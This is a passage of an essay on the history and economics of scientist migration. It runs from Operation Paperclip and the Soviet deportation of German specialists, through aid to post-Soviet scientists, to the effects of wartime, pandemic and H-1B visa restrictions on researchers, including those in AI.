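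By 1951 the denial policy was also causing diplomatic trouble, because West Germany now had its own government. JIOA recruiters were pressing scientists there to move to America under Project 63. According to letters in the CIA's *Reply to Memoranda* (1951), American officials in Frankfurt sent the recruiters home just in time to prevent formal protests from the German government and probably from the British. The CIA's *Conversation with Mr. Park Armstrong, Department of State* (1951) records the British view that the recruiting was "a clumsy approach" and helped communist propaganda.

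### The rule against active Nazis

Truman's policy barred active Nazis but not nominal party members. The JIOA decided who counted as active, and it wanted the recruits. Its director, Captain Bosquet Wev, conceded in 1948 that most of the German scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or an affiliated body. He argued that with very few exceptions they had joined under pressures that affected everyone in Germany, and that worrying about it now was "beating a dead Nazi horse". He worried instead that delay would send them to the Russians.

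The aim of keeping scientists from the Soviet Union therefore weakened the screening. If officials expected Moscow to hire a man they rejected, they had a reason to rush his case rather than examine his past closely. The historian Brian Crim told Djangi that the paperclips that gave the programme its name signalled to investigators that they should give a file only a cursory look. According to the committee memorandum, clerks used them to attach the recruits' papers to ordinary immigration forms. Some later writers accused officials of breaking the president's order outright, but other historians reject that charge. Officials could admit most of the people they wanted by accepting that their Nazi membership had been a formality.

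Hubertus Strughold, for example, had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine. In a 1947 report, American intelligence inferred from his career that he must have fully agreed with Nazism, though colleagues described him as indifferent or opposed to it. Wev gave him a security certificate in 1948. In 1952, asked on a government form whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organisation, he answered, "Not in my opinion." He denied any part in Nazi experiments on prisoners. The US Air Force named a library after him in 1977.

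The rocket engineers' record was worse. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built V-2s in the tunnels near Nordhausen, and thousands of them died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards. Mick writes that the leading engineers regularly visited the tunnels, and that Arthur Rudolph, who managed production there, was one of those who had requested prisoners. Rudolph went to the United States and helped develop the Saturn V moon rocket. The Justice Department did not assemble a war crimes case against him until the early 1980s, and in 1984 he gave up his citizenship and left the country to avoid a trial.

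Crim points out that hundreds of committed Nazis received American citizenship and excellent jobs while the United States was keeping Holocaust survivors out. The evasion also protected people like Rudolph from investigation for decades, and by then many witnesses were dead.

### Operation Osoaviakhim

The Soviet Union at first put German experts to work in its zone of Germany. It reopened laboratories, paid well and sent Soviet engineers to work beside the Germans. By 1946 Soviet officials had several reasons to end this arrangement. The four powers had banned military research in Germany, so an inspection would have been embarrassing. The Germans could be lured across a poorly guarded zonal border, and they were learning about Soviet plans for new rockets. Soviet officials therefore decided to move all of them to the Soviet Union.

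RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* reports that the Soviet government issued its first deportation decree, for 1,400 aviation workers, in April 1946. By October the security police had a list of about 2,200 specialists, more than half of them in aircraft and cruise missiles, 500 in rockets and 350 in radar and radio. The police planned to take them all at once so that nobody could be warned and escape.

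The operation, codenamed Osoaviakhim, took place on October 22, 1946. Soldiers woke the specialists in the early hours and told them they were leaving for Russia. At Dessau, armed men entered the homes of some 700 employees of the aircraft maker Junkers at about four in the morning, according to an informant's account in the CIA's *Soviet Deportation of Junkers' Employees*. Families could bring their furniture. One group of rocket engineers spent the evening at a banquet given by a Soviet officer while soldiers packed their belongings.

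Hall reports that 92 trains took 2,552 specialists, or 6,560 people including their families. Mick gives about 2,300 specialists, and about 3,000 for all of 1945 to 1947. Nearly all of them had already been working for the Soviet Union. Osoaviakhim therefore served more to keep experts than to recruit them, and in that sense it also denied them to rival powers.

In the following days, Germans who feared they would be next overwhelmed the British recruiting office in Berlin, and one man asked the British to arrest him for his own safety. Ulrich Capeller, a physicist from Jena, jumped from a moving train and reached the British. When the Western powers complained, the Soviet commander in Germany, Marshal Sokolovsky, reportedly replied that he had never asked at what hour they took their own technicians.

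### What the deported specialists did

The rocket group shows what the Soviet Union wanted from the Germans. It had 177 specialists, led by Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2 under Wernher von Braun. They helped Soviet engineers write Russian documentation for the missile, set up production and prepare test flights. In the autumn of 1947, a year after the deportation, the joint team launched eleven V-2s from a new range at Kapustin Yar.

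After that their work became less useful. Gröttrup's team designed an improved missile, the G-1, and a panel of Soviet experts approved it in September 1947 but asked for more detailed work. This became the usual answer to German proposals. Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, was developing his own successor to the V-2, and his team could study the German designs while the Germans saw little of his. By the beginning of 1949 nearly all the Germans working for the armaments ministry were on Gorodomlya, a lake island northwest of Moscow that one of them, Kurt Magnus, called a "Gulag-de-luxe".

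The German specialists in the Soviet Union lived well by Soviet standards, but they could not leave. Gröttrup earned 8,500 roubles a month, when Korolev earned 6,000 and an average Russian engineer about 1,000. The Germans could complain to Stalin in writing, and a few went on strike without punishment, although the courts gave two alleged strike leaders 25 years in prison.

For the first two or three years, many of the specialists believed that good work would get them sent home. But when they finished a project, the ministries paid them a bonus and set a new task. Some specialists on the island began holding back ideas as early as 1947, and after 1949 many of the leading scientists refused new responsibilities because they had noticed that being useful prolonged their stay. Most of Gröttrup's group declined to work on a new anti-aircraft missile. Those who accepted were moved to another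 laboratory and got home several years after the last of those who had refused.

Isolation also made the Germans less useful, because they could not keep up with Soviet research and their knowledge went out of date. The ministries eventually wanted to be rid of them because of the cost. But the leading scientists had learned too much about Soviet work, so the authorities held them for one to five years after their projects ended. The rocket-engine specialists went home by the end of 1950, and other groups followed during the 1950s. The authorities had reason to delay, since British and American intelligence officers sought out returning scientists and questioned them in an operation called Dragon Return.

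### Britain, France and Argentina

Britain recruited more than 800 German scientists, engineers and technicians, usually after a short visit. From late 1946 a reception centre in London housed 25 to 30 specialists at a time for up to six weeks, while officials questioned them and introduced them to firms and laboratories that might hire them.

Britain had a separate scheme, called Matchbox, mainly to keep German experts from going east. It put them and their families up in hotels in the British zone, safe from Soviet offers or kidnapping, until someone found them a job. By April 1948, 321 specialists had passed through it, and the government was paying 286 of them as consultants. Because of the scheme's main aim, selection was loose, and a British official complained that some guests had become permanent residents.

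Britain also encouraged other countries to take experts it did not want. Australia recruited 150. The British considered the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt too compromised to employ and tried to send him to India. He went to Spain instead, and later to Egypt, where German rocket engineers also found work.

France wanted to rebuild its own science after the occupation and was less strict about procedure. It hired jet-engine specialists and kept tight control of the German institutes in its zone. French officials once seized the chemical weapons expert Otto Ambros, who was on his way to detention before a war crimes trial, and put him to work at a factory in Ludwigshafen. The British and Americans distrusted the French, partly because they feared that German knowledge would reach the Soviet Union through France.

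Argentina offered German engineers the chance to lead a whole programme, which the larger powers often did not. Kurt Tank, the former chief designer at Focke-Wulf, arrived in 1948 and took charge of designing a jet fighter, the Pulqui II, at the state aircraft works in Córdoba. According to Inventing Europe's *Forcefully evacuated or voluntarily abducted?*, he based it on a design he had made in wartime Germany. Like Turkey in the 1930s, Argentina had trouble keeping the people it attracted, and Tank and his team later moved to India.

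### Did contracts work better than force?

The rocket engineers who went to America were far more successful than those who went to Russia, as Mick notes. Von Braun's team built missiles for the US Army and moved to NASA in 1960. Watkins (2014), in *Operation Paperclip*, counts another 120 Germans besides von Braun among the developers of the Saturn V. Gröttrup's designs for the Soviets were never built. The two groups differed in too many ways to conclude from this that voluntary contracts get more out of experts than force does.

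The Americans had von Braun and most of his senior colleagues. Only 24 of the 177 German rocket specialists in the Soviet Union had doctorates, and only a minority of all the experts deported there had a university degree. We can learn little about rockets by comparing the two programmes as a whole, because their mix of fields was different. More than half the people on the Soviet list worked on aircraft and cruise missiles, while Paperclip also supplied American laboratories with specialists in electronics, optics and medicine.

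Limited access probably explains much of the result. Soviet officials kept the Germans away from work on new rockets because they had Korolev and wanted to train their own people, and they would have excluded a volunteer on Gorodomlya for the same reasons. Pay cannot explain the result, since the Soviet Union paid its Germans more than its own engineers.

The American and Soviet recruits also differed less in freedom than the words "contract" and "force" suggest. Paperclip recruits began in military custody, although they could decline the invitation and some did. On the Soviet side, the physicist Heinz Barwich chose to go because he had no job, three small children and a fourth on the way. An observer in 1946 might have expected the Soviet programme to do better, since Gröttrup had better working conditions than von Braun and more influence over his work. He had these advantages because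 Moscow had decided to build long-range rockets and Washington had not.

Comparing the same people at different times is more useful. The leading rocket engineers resented their deportation but worked hard at first. Their effort declined when they realised that finishing a project would not get them home. This suggests that a state can use force to quickly extract what experts already know, but has more trouble getting new ideas from people who see no end to their captivity. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the engineers' knowledge was also going out of date over those years and, as Mick observes, nobody can tell whether a scientist is unwilling or unable to be creative.

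No study appears to have measured how any of these programmes affected technology, for example by comparing similar patents or weapons projects with and without German recruits. Historians rely on individual cases and informed judgement. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist who came to the United States under Paperclip, patented a method for isolating components on a chip, which was important to the first integrated circuits. Crim thinks that von Braun saved the United States a few years of missile development and that the lasting effect on American science was smaller than people imagine. Hall believes that the effect on Britain was large but concedes that it is notoriously hard to measure.

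It is similarly uncertain how much was achieved by denying German specialists to the Soviet Union. In 1946, British agents in Germany judged that denial might delay Soviet work but had hardly prevented it, and that a first-rate man was valuable mainly for the time he saved. A British intelligence report of April 1948 concluded that the loss of good specialists had slowed several aircraft firms under Soviet control. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower gave much of the credit to German experts working for the Soviets. By then, Soviet engineers had been developing their rockets for years without giving the Germans a real part in the work.

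## What became of Soviet scientists when their state stopped paying them

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its scientists were in little physical danger, and most of them were free to travel for the first time in their careers. But the state had paid for nearly all Soviet science, and the governments that replaced it could not afford to. Western officials expected mass emigration and feared that weapons experts would end up in Iran or North Korea. Many scientists emigrated, but far more stayed and gave up research.

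### The fall in funding

In the late 1980s, about 97% of Soviet science funding came from the central budget, and roughly three quarters of all research and development was for defence. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that Russia's spending on civilian science fell from 1.03% of gross national product in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992 and 0.28% in 1998, while the economy itself was shrinking. Research institutes almost stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries. The government worried more about striking miners and discontented soldiers than about protesting researchers.

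Salaries were often too low to live on. The economist Ina Ganguli (2011) reports in *Saving Soviet Science* that some scientists earned $7 a month, or even 20 cents, when the average Russian wage was about $26. Others received nothing for months. Hyperinflation had wiped out scientists' savings, and some laboratories had water and telephone service only part of the time.

### Three ways out

A scientist in this position could emigrate, find other work at home, or stay at an institute that had little money for research.

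Nobody knows exactly how many scientists emigrated. For 1993 to 1996, Dezhina and Graham found estimates as low as 7,000 researchers and as high as 30,000 to 40,000. The Russian science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent departures a year, which is probably too low, since many people left on temporary contracts and never returned. US census data suggest that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States alone during the 1990s (Ganguli 2014, *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*).

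Even by the highest estimate of emigration, far more people left science for other work inside Russia than went abroad. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites an estimate that Russian institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and between 650,000 and 750,000 in 1994, a loss of around 300,000 in three years. Emigrants made up about 2% of that loss at the ministry's rate, and a tenth at the highest estimate of about 10,000 a year. Dezhina and Graham cite a similar ratio for the peak years of emigration, with ten people leaving science for other work in Russia for every one who went abroad.

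The people who stayed at the institutes are harder to count, because many were scientists in name only. Glenn Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, estimated that only 100,000 of Russia's 500,000 or so official researchers spent at least half their time on research in 1999. The others kept their posts for companionship and for modest health and pension benefits. Russians called those who earned their living elsewhere "ghost members" of their institutes. Schweitzer's estimate was an informed guess, though he had run a programme for Russian weapons scientists and knew many institutes first-hand.

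Staying at their institutes was therefore the most common choice for scientists, though those who stayed were often employed only on paper. Among those who left, far more took other work in Russia than emigrated. One Moscow institute that had worked on missile defence shrank from more than 10,000 employees to 2,500. It rented four floors to Chinese traders who sold leather jackets and furs. Physicists in the city repaired video recorders to get by.

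Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the Soviet Union had built a larger scientific workforce than Russia could support. But directors told the National Research Council's committee that many of their best people had gone into business, and several said the average age of their remaining scientists was over 50. The committee concluded that these departures had hurt Russian science more than emigration had.

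### Who emigrated

In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in leading Soviet journals just before the collapse. The few who emigrated were more productive than those who stayed, as well as younger and more often men. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, adds that they were also more likely to come from Moscow and to have written a paper with someone outside the Soviet Union. A foreign co-author could vouch for a scientist, much as Courant had done for his former colleagues in the 1930s, though these studies do not show whether such contacts caused people to leave.

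Ganguli identified emigrants by the addresses on their papers and found 809 who had moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002. This is far below the census estimate because the method counts only people who had published in leading journals and continued to publish after they moved. Many emigrants did not continue in science abroad. Dezhina and Graham report that about 70% of those who left before 1992 did, but only 20% to 40% of those who left in 1992 and 1993.

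At first, where people went depended heavily on which countries would admit them. Germany and Israel took about 80% of the early emigrants, many of whom were ethnic Germans or Jews with a right to settle there. Many of the scientists in this group later moved to the United States for better research conditions. Foreign demand also affected who could leave. Physicists and mathematicians made up more than half of the emigrants in 1992 and 1993, but American demand for them then fell, and biologists and programmers became more prominent among those leaving.

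People who left around the time of the collapse may also have had different reasons from those who left later. *Persecution and Migrant Self-Selection*, a study of census data from Germany, Israel and the United States, found that the earlier migrants from the communist bloc were better educated and did better in their new countries. They were also more likely to have fled persecution, which can drive out people who otherwise had good reasons to stay. The study covers migrants in general, not just scientists.

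Mathematicians left in especially large numbers. George Borjas and Kirk Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012) reports that more than 1,000, nearly a tenth of all Soviet mathematicians, went abroad, about 30% of them to the United States. They needed no laboratory, and because of their long isolation they had results and methods that were new to Western colleagues. Some American mathematicians lost out in the competition for jobs. A later study covering 1993 to 2015, described by the broadcaster RFE/RL, found that more than a third of those who went to the West moved to the United States, with France a distant second.

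### An American visa for weapons scientists

The United States tried both to admit Soviet weapons experts and to pay them to stay home. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of October 1992 offered permanent residence to scientists and engineers from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. They did not need a job offer, a requirement that had been the main obstacle for refugee professors in the 1930s.

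The Act allowed for only 750 scientists, not counting their families, and it expired after four years. Congress revived it in 2002 and raised the limit to 950. By Schweitzer's estimate, about 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that a state trying to build such weapons might want. About 30,000 had worked in aerospace, 20,000 in the nuclear complex and 10,000 on chemical and biological weapons. American officials had at first worried about only about 500 people who could lead a weapons programme. Schweitzer thought this was a mistake, because most of these countries already had leaders and needed engineers and technicians with practical experience.

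### Soros's $500 grants

In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union and set up the International Science Foundation to distribute it. The foundation's first programme was meant as emergency aid. Within four months it gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in basic research.

The foundation had no time to review proposals, so it used a simple rule. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, and worked abroad for no more than three months that year.

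The rule let Ganguli compare almost identical scientists, only some of whom qualified. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992. The first qualified because of an earlier paper from 1988, while the second's earlier paper came out in 1987, a year too soon to count. Nobody could have known in 1987 that the date would matter, so if the first physicist published more than the second after 1993, the grant is a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

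Many people who qualified did not apply, so meeting the cut-off raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points. Between 1994 and 1997, scientists just above the cut-off published on average about 0.4 more papers than those just below it. If the grants caused the whole difference, each grant led to about 2.7 extra papers (0.4 divided by 0.15). Ganguli's full statistical model gives a lower figure for those years.

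| Outcome | Scientists just below the cut-off | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 more |
| Papers published, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 more |
| Published at least one paper, 1998–2002 | 50% | 40 percentage points more |

On these estimates, Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. The figures are uncertain because dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies any error. They also apply only to people near the cut-off, who had published less than most recipients. A more cautious comparison of everyone just above and just below the cut-off, whether or not they took the money, found that those who qualified published about 20% more papers a year, which probably understates the effect of a grant. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, also found that the grants more than doubled publications near the cut-off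 and had lasting effects.

Most research on grants in rich countries finds much smaller effects, because a scientist who misses one grant can usually get another. Regional differences within the former Soviet Union fit this explanation. A grant had a large effect on whether a scientist stayed in research, except in Moscow, where there were more jobs and more foreign donors and a grant had no effect.

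The effect on emigration was less clear. A grant could remove the need to leave but could also pay for a plane ticket. Ganguli found no significant effect overall, but among Moscow scientists who continued to publish, a grant lowered the emigration rate by 32 percentage points. This result is tentative because it did not appear in the second comparison. The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams, and those grants seem to have made the team leaders more likely to emigrate later, perhaps because they had been able to keep up their research.

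### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

Soros's programme was for basic scientists with published work. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow for people whose work had been secret. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kiev. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes the centres' purpose as giving scientists research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge.

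Western governments expected the crisis to last only a few years, so these programmes typically paid for civilian projects lasting one or two years. According to Schweitzer, the Moscow centre's former executive director, the programmes involved tens of thousands of former weapons specialists. But many projects ended when the first grant did. Most were too close to basic research to interest Russian companies, and the Russian government did not take over the costs, though donors had hoped it would.

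For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes to find out whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. Half of those surveyed had received such grants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a talk by Ball, reports that 21% would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, including 12% of scientists with Western grants and 25% of those without.

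The survey cannot establish Ball's conclusion that "the programs work", because scientists who won Western grants may have been better researchers, or more interested in working with the West, and therefore less tempted by Iran even without the grants. Rejected applicants would have made a fairer comparison, but they were only 12% of the sample, and the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied. The survey was also part of an evaluation of the American government's support for the Moscow centre, which paid for it.

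The nuclear ministry refused to let the survey team into its institutes, so the sample leaves out the scientists who caused the most concern. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were no more willing to move than those who had not. Most respondents supported controls on weapons researchers working abroad.

### How many went to Iran or North Korea?

The predicted exodus of weapons experts did not happen. Schweitzer reports that few had sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories for other work in Russia.

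Foreign states did try to recruit them. In 1998 two American journalists found Iranian business cards at several former biological weapons institutes near Moscow. Iranian officials had offered salaries of $5,000 a month, and two people told the journalists that they knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had travelled to Iran. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that claimed to have files on hundreds of Soviet weapons experts willing to work abroad. Nobody seems to know whether the company placed any of them.

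The best-known individual case, that of Vyacheslav Danilenko, is disputed. In 2011 press reports said that Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, had helped Iran's nuclear programme. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) notes that he denied this and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In 1992 Russian security officers reportedly stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to fly to North Korea. There is little public evidence about whether any others got through.

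A count of emigrants would miss much of the problem, because experts could pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the main risk had shifted to Russian institutes training foreign specialists. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Experts could also pass on knowledge during short official trips. Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of the roughly 4,000 Russian researchers working abroad on contracts in 1996 were in countries that worried the West.

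### Why small payments could compete

A month of Iranian pay was worth ten of Soros's grants, but a recruiter had to compensate scientists for leaving home, losing touch with the scientific mainstream and possibly getting into trouble with the Russian security services. A donor who paid scientists where they already lived had to cover only their living costs and some research, both of which were very cheap in dollars after the rouble collapsed. The grants also gave scientists something to do, which British officials had failed to provide for idle German scientists in 1946.

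Weapons experts also had reasons to stay besides Western money. Schweitzer thought most of them were loyal to Russia and aware of the dangers of passing on what they knew. The Russian government also cut weapons institutes less than others. Staff at Arzamas-16, a major nuclear weapons centre, fell only from about 25,000 to 20,000. Even so, staff at Chelyabinsk-70, another weapons centre, went unpaid for months, and its director killed himself in 1996. Nobody has separated the effect of foreign grants from these other influences, so the evidence that grants kept scientists in research is much stronger than the evidence that they kept weapons experts out of Iran.

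The payments were possible because the collapse had left the donors' own economies unharmed. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main research foundation, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of Russian basic science in 1995. Donors could also identify active basic researchers from journals, and recipients still had institutes to work in. The funding also had to continue. Schweitzer saw that by 1999, after years without a recovery, Russian institutes were becoming less selective about their funders.

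## How closed borders redirect researchers

After 1991 most Soviet scientists could travel but had little money for research. Researchers sometimes have a salary and a working laboratory but cannot cross a border. Most of them stay where they are. Some work remotely with foreign colleagues or take a job in a third country, and some students never begin a career abroad because they cannot get there to study. The First World War and COVID-19 both closed borders for years. Recent visa rules have made moving harder or more expensive without closing borders entirely.

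### Science in two camps

Before 1914 scientists in Germany, Britain and France read one another's journals and met at international congresses. The war stopped most of this. In October 1914, 93 prominent Germans, including the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto denying that their army had committed atrocities in Belgium, and many Allied scientists wanted no further contact with them. In 1919 the Allied academies founded the International Research Council, which kept Germany and its wartime partners out of the new scientific unions and many congresses. It lifted the ban in 1926.

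Some work still got through via neutral countries. Albert Einstein published the general theory of relativity in Berlin in 1915, and Arthur Eddington, an astronomer in Cambridge, learned of it from Willem de Sitter, a colleague in the Netherlands. In 1919 Eddington helped organise the eclipse expeditions that tested it.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), measured what the split cost. They first checked that less knowledge was crossing borders. After 1914 scientists cited less recent research from abroad, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar. (They compared the titles with latent semantic analysis, a method that scores two texts as similar if they use words that tend to occur together.)

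Scientific output might have fallen anyway, since the war took people and money out of laboratories. The researchers therefore used prewar citations to identify scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad, and compared them with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. For example, a country's chemists might have built mostly on German papers, and its mathematicians on one another's. Both groups went through the same war, but only the chemists lost access to the work they depended on. If their output fell further than the mathematicians', the loss of access is a likely reason.

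The scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines.

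The comparison would mislead if armies had drawn more heavily on the fields that depended on foreign research. It also cannot separate the damage caused by losing journals from the damage caused by losing visits, because scientists lost both at about the same time, unlike in 2020, when they lost only the visits.

### Borders in the pandemic

On January 31, 2020, President Trump barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days from entering the United States. By the end of May, similar bans covered Iran, most of continental Europe, Britain, Ireland and Brazil. The bans depended on where people had been rather than their nationality, so some Chinese students spent two weeks in a third country before flying to the United States. This worked only for people who already had a visa, because American consulates around the world stopped routine visa services in March.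 A researcher with a signed job contract could be stuck at home, unable to get a visa interview.

In June 2020 Trump also suspended new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled staff, and L-1 visas, which companies use to transfer employees from foreign offices. The suspension lasted until the end of March 2021. Its stated purpose was to protect American jobs, not to limit the spread of COVID-19. It did not apply to people already in the country or to visiting professors and research scholars.

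American consulates issued the following numbers of visas, to the nearest thousand.

| Year to September | Student visas (F-1) | Skilled-worker visas (H-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 364,000 | 188,000 |
| 2020 | 111,000 | 125,000 |
| 2021 | 358,000 | 62,000 |
| 2022 | 411,000 | 206,000 |

The number of student visas issued by the United States fell by 69% in one year and recovered almost completely in the next. From April to September 2020, consulates issued about 800 student visas to people from mainland China, compared with about 90,000 in the same months of 2019. The number of foreigners starting at American universities fell by 46% that autumn, even counting those who started online from home, but was nearly back to normal a year later. Many students had evidently postponed their plans.

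Skilled-worker visas took longer to recover, even though employers were still offering jobs. In March 2021 employers entered 308,613 registrations in the annual H-1B lottery, up from 274,237 a year earlier, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS releases FY 2026 H-1B registration statistics*. The fall in visas overstates the number of people shut out, because the figures include renewals. An Indian engineer in Seattle whose visa had expired, for example, could keep working legally and had good reason not to fly home for a new one.

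China kept its border closed for much longer. In March 2020 it stopped admitting nearly all foreigners, including those with valid visas and residence permits. It had hosted almost half a million foreign students before the pandemic, and many of those who were outside China when the border closed studied online for more than two years. China began issuing student visas again in August 2022 and ended quarantine for arrivals in January 2023. By then only a few hundred Americans were studying there, down from about 11,000 before the pandemic.

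Australia went further than most democracies by requiring its own citizens and permanent residents to get an exemption to go abroad, from March 2020 to November 2021. A scientist with a job overseas had grounds to apply, since the government made exceptions for essential work and for people with a compelling reason to be away for at least three months. Border restrictions reduced arrivals more than departures. In the year to June 2021, about 85,000 more people left Australia than moved there, its first net loss from migration since the 1940s.

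There is no good estimate of how the closures alone affected AI researchers. The share of NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions rose sharply between 2019 and 2022, but Chinese universities and companies were growing quickly at the time, and American policy toward Chinese researchers was changing for reasons unrelated to the virus. In May 2020, for example, the United States barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions it believed were helping China's military.

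Chinese students were also turning away from America before COVID-19. Economania blog's *Science under strain* (2025) describes a study by Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao, which found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a doctoral programme in the United States. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. Comparing 2019 with 2022 without accounting for this trend would overstate the pandemic's effect.

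### How much could remote work replace?

Remote work was a good substitute for some kinds of travel. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, had planned to meet in Addis Ababa in April 2020, partly because Canada had refused visas to many African researchers invited to an earlier AI conference in Montreal. When borders closed, the conference moved online, and about 5,600 people took part, roughly twice as many as attended in person the year before. The move made it easier for researchers who could rarely get a visa or pay for a flight to take part.

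Working together every day from a distance was harder. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied the emails, calls and meetings of about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the first half of 2020. Some had already worked remotely, or with remote colleagues, before the pandemic, which helped to separate the effect of remote work from the other changes that spring. Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people outside their own group by about a quarter, and raised the share they spent with people they already knew well.

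All of these employees worked for one company in one country, so the study did not directly examine borders. But its results suggest that remote work is better for maintaining existing partnerships than for starting new ones. An AI researcher who has spent three years in a lab can log in to its computers from another country and keep working, but a doctoral student who has never met the team would find it much harder to pick up its tacit knowledge.

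Remote research also requires a reliable network connection and an employer that allows it. Frontier labs have strong reasons to restrict access from abroad to their weights and training code, and many of their staff could not do their jobs without that access.

### Jobs that moved after visa refusals

A company that cannot bring someone to the United States can employ that person, or someone similar, in another country. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) examines how often this happens by linking H-1B visa records with data on the foreign offices of American multinationals.

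Glennon made two comparisons between companies. The first used a change in the law in 2004, when the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. This affected companies that depended on foreign staff far more than others, and the dependent companies then increased employment at their foreign offices by 27% more than the others did, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The second used the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when so many employers applied that the government chose among their petitions at random. Because chance decided which companies lost more often, later differences in their hiring abroad were probably due to the refusals.

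Glennon estimates that for every ten visas refused, companies hired about four people abroad, and the most international companies hired about nine. The data count employees in each country and do not follow individuals, so it is unclear whether the people hired were the same ones who had been refused.

Glennon found that the new jobs were mainly in Canada, India and China. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so companies could hire there without moving anyone. Canada is nearby and admits skilled workers more readily. When Microsoft announced a software centre near Vancouver in 2007, it said the office would help it keep people who had immigration problems in the United States.

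The same thing may be happening in AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company and a heavy user of H-1B visas, has moved to expand in India as the rules have tightened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). In such cases the company keeps the work of an employee who lives under another government.

Small companies have fewer ways around a visa refusal because they have no foreign office, in Bengaluru for example, where they could send the worker instead. In testimony to the US Senate, Glennon said that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

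### The American visa fee

The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) explains that a proclamation Trump signed on September 19, 2025 required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition. They had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000. Officials later clarified that the charge did not apply to most people already in the United States, such as graduates moving from a student visa to a job. The physics society AIP notes that this removed a major obstacle to their staying. A company therefore had to pay the charge to hire an AI researcher living in Zurich, but not to hire a Swiss graduate of Stanford who was already in the country.

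In February 2026 a government lawyer told a court that only about 70 employers had paid the fee, according to The American Bazaar. That spring employers entered 211,600 registrations in the H-1B lottery, 38.5% fewer than the year before (SHRM, *USCIS reaches FY2027 H-1B visa cap*). The fee cannot explain all of the drop. The number of people registered had already fallen by about a fifth the previous year, before the fee existed. The government had also changed the lottery to favour higher-paid jobs (National Law Review, *DHS Announces Final Rule Establishing Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*, 2025).

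The Center for Immigration Studies' *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas* explains that fewer registrations did not mean fewer visas, because employers still wanted far more than the 85,000 available each year. The centre favours lower immigration and was disappointed by the result, but its arithmetic is sound. The fee and the new lottery mostly changed who got the places. Among those selected, 71.5% had an advanced degree from an American university, up from 57% a year earlier. The changes therefore improved the chances of someone finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley and reduced those of someone with the same skills in Paris or Bengaluru.

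Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. On June 8, 2026, another federal judge ruled that it usurped Congress's power over immigration and taxes, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *Federal judge blocks $100,000 fee for H-1B visa applications* (2026). An appeals court briefly let the government keep charging the fee, but on July 24 it refused to reinstate the fee during the appeal (National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026)). Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a judge in California also struck down the policies that put the fee into effect.

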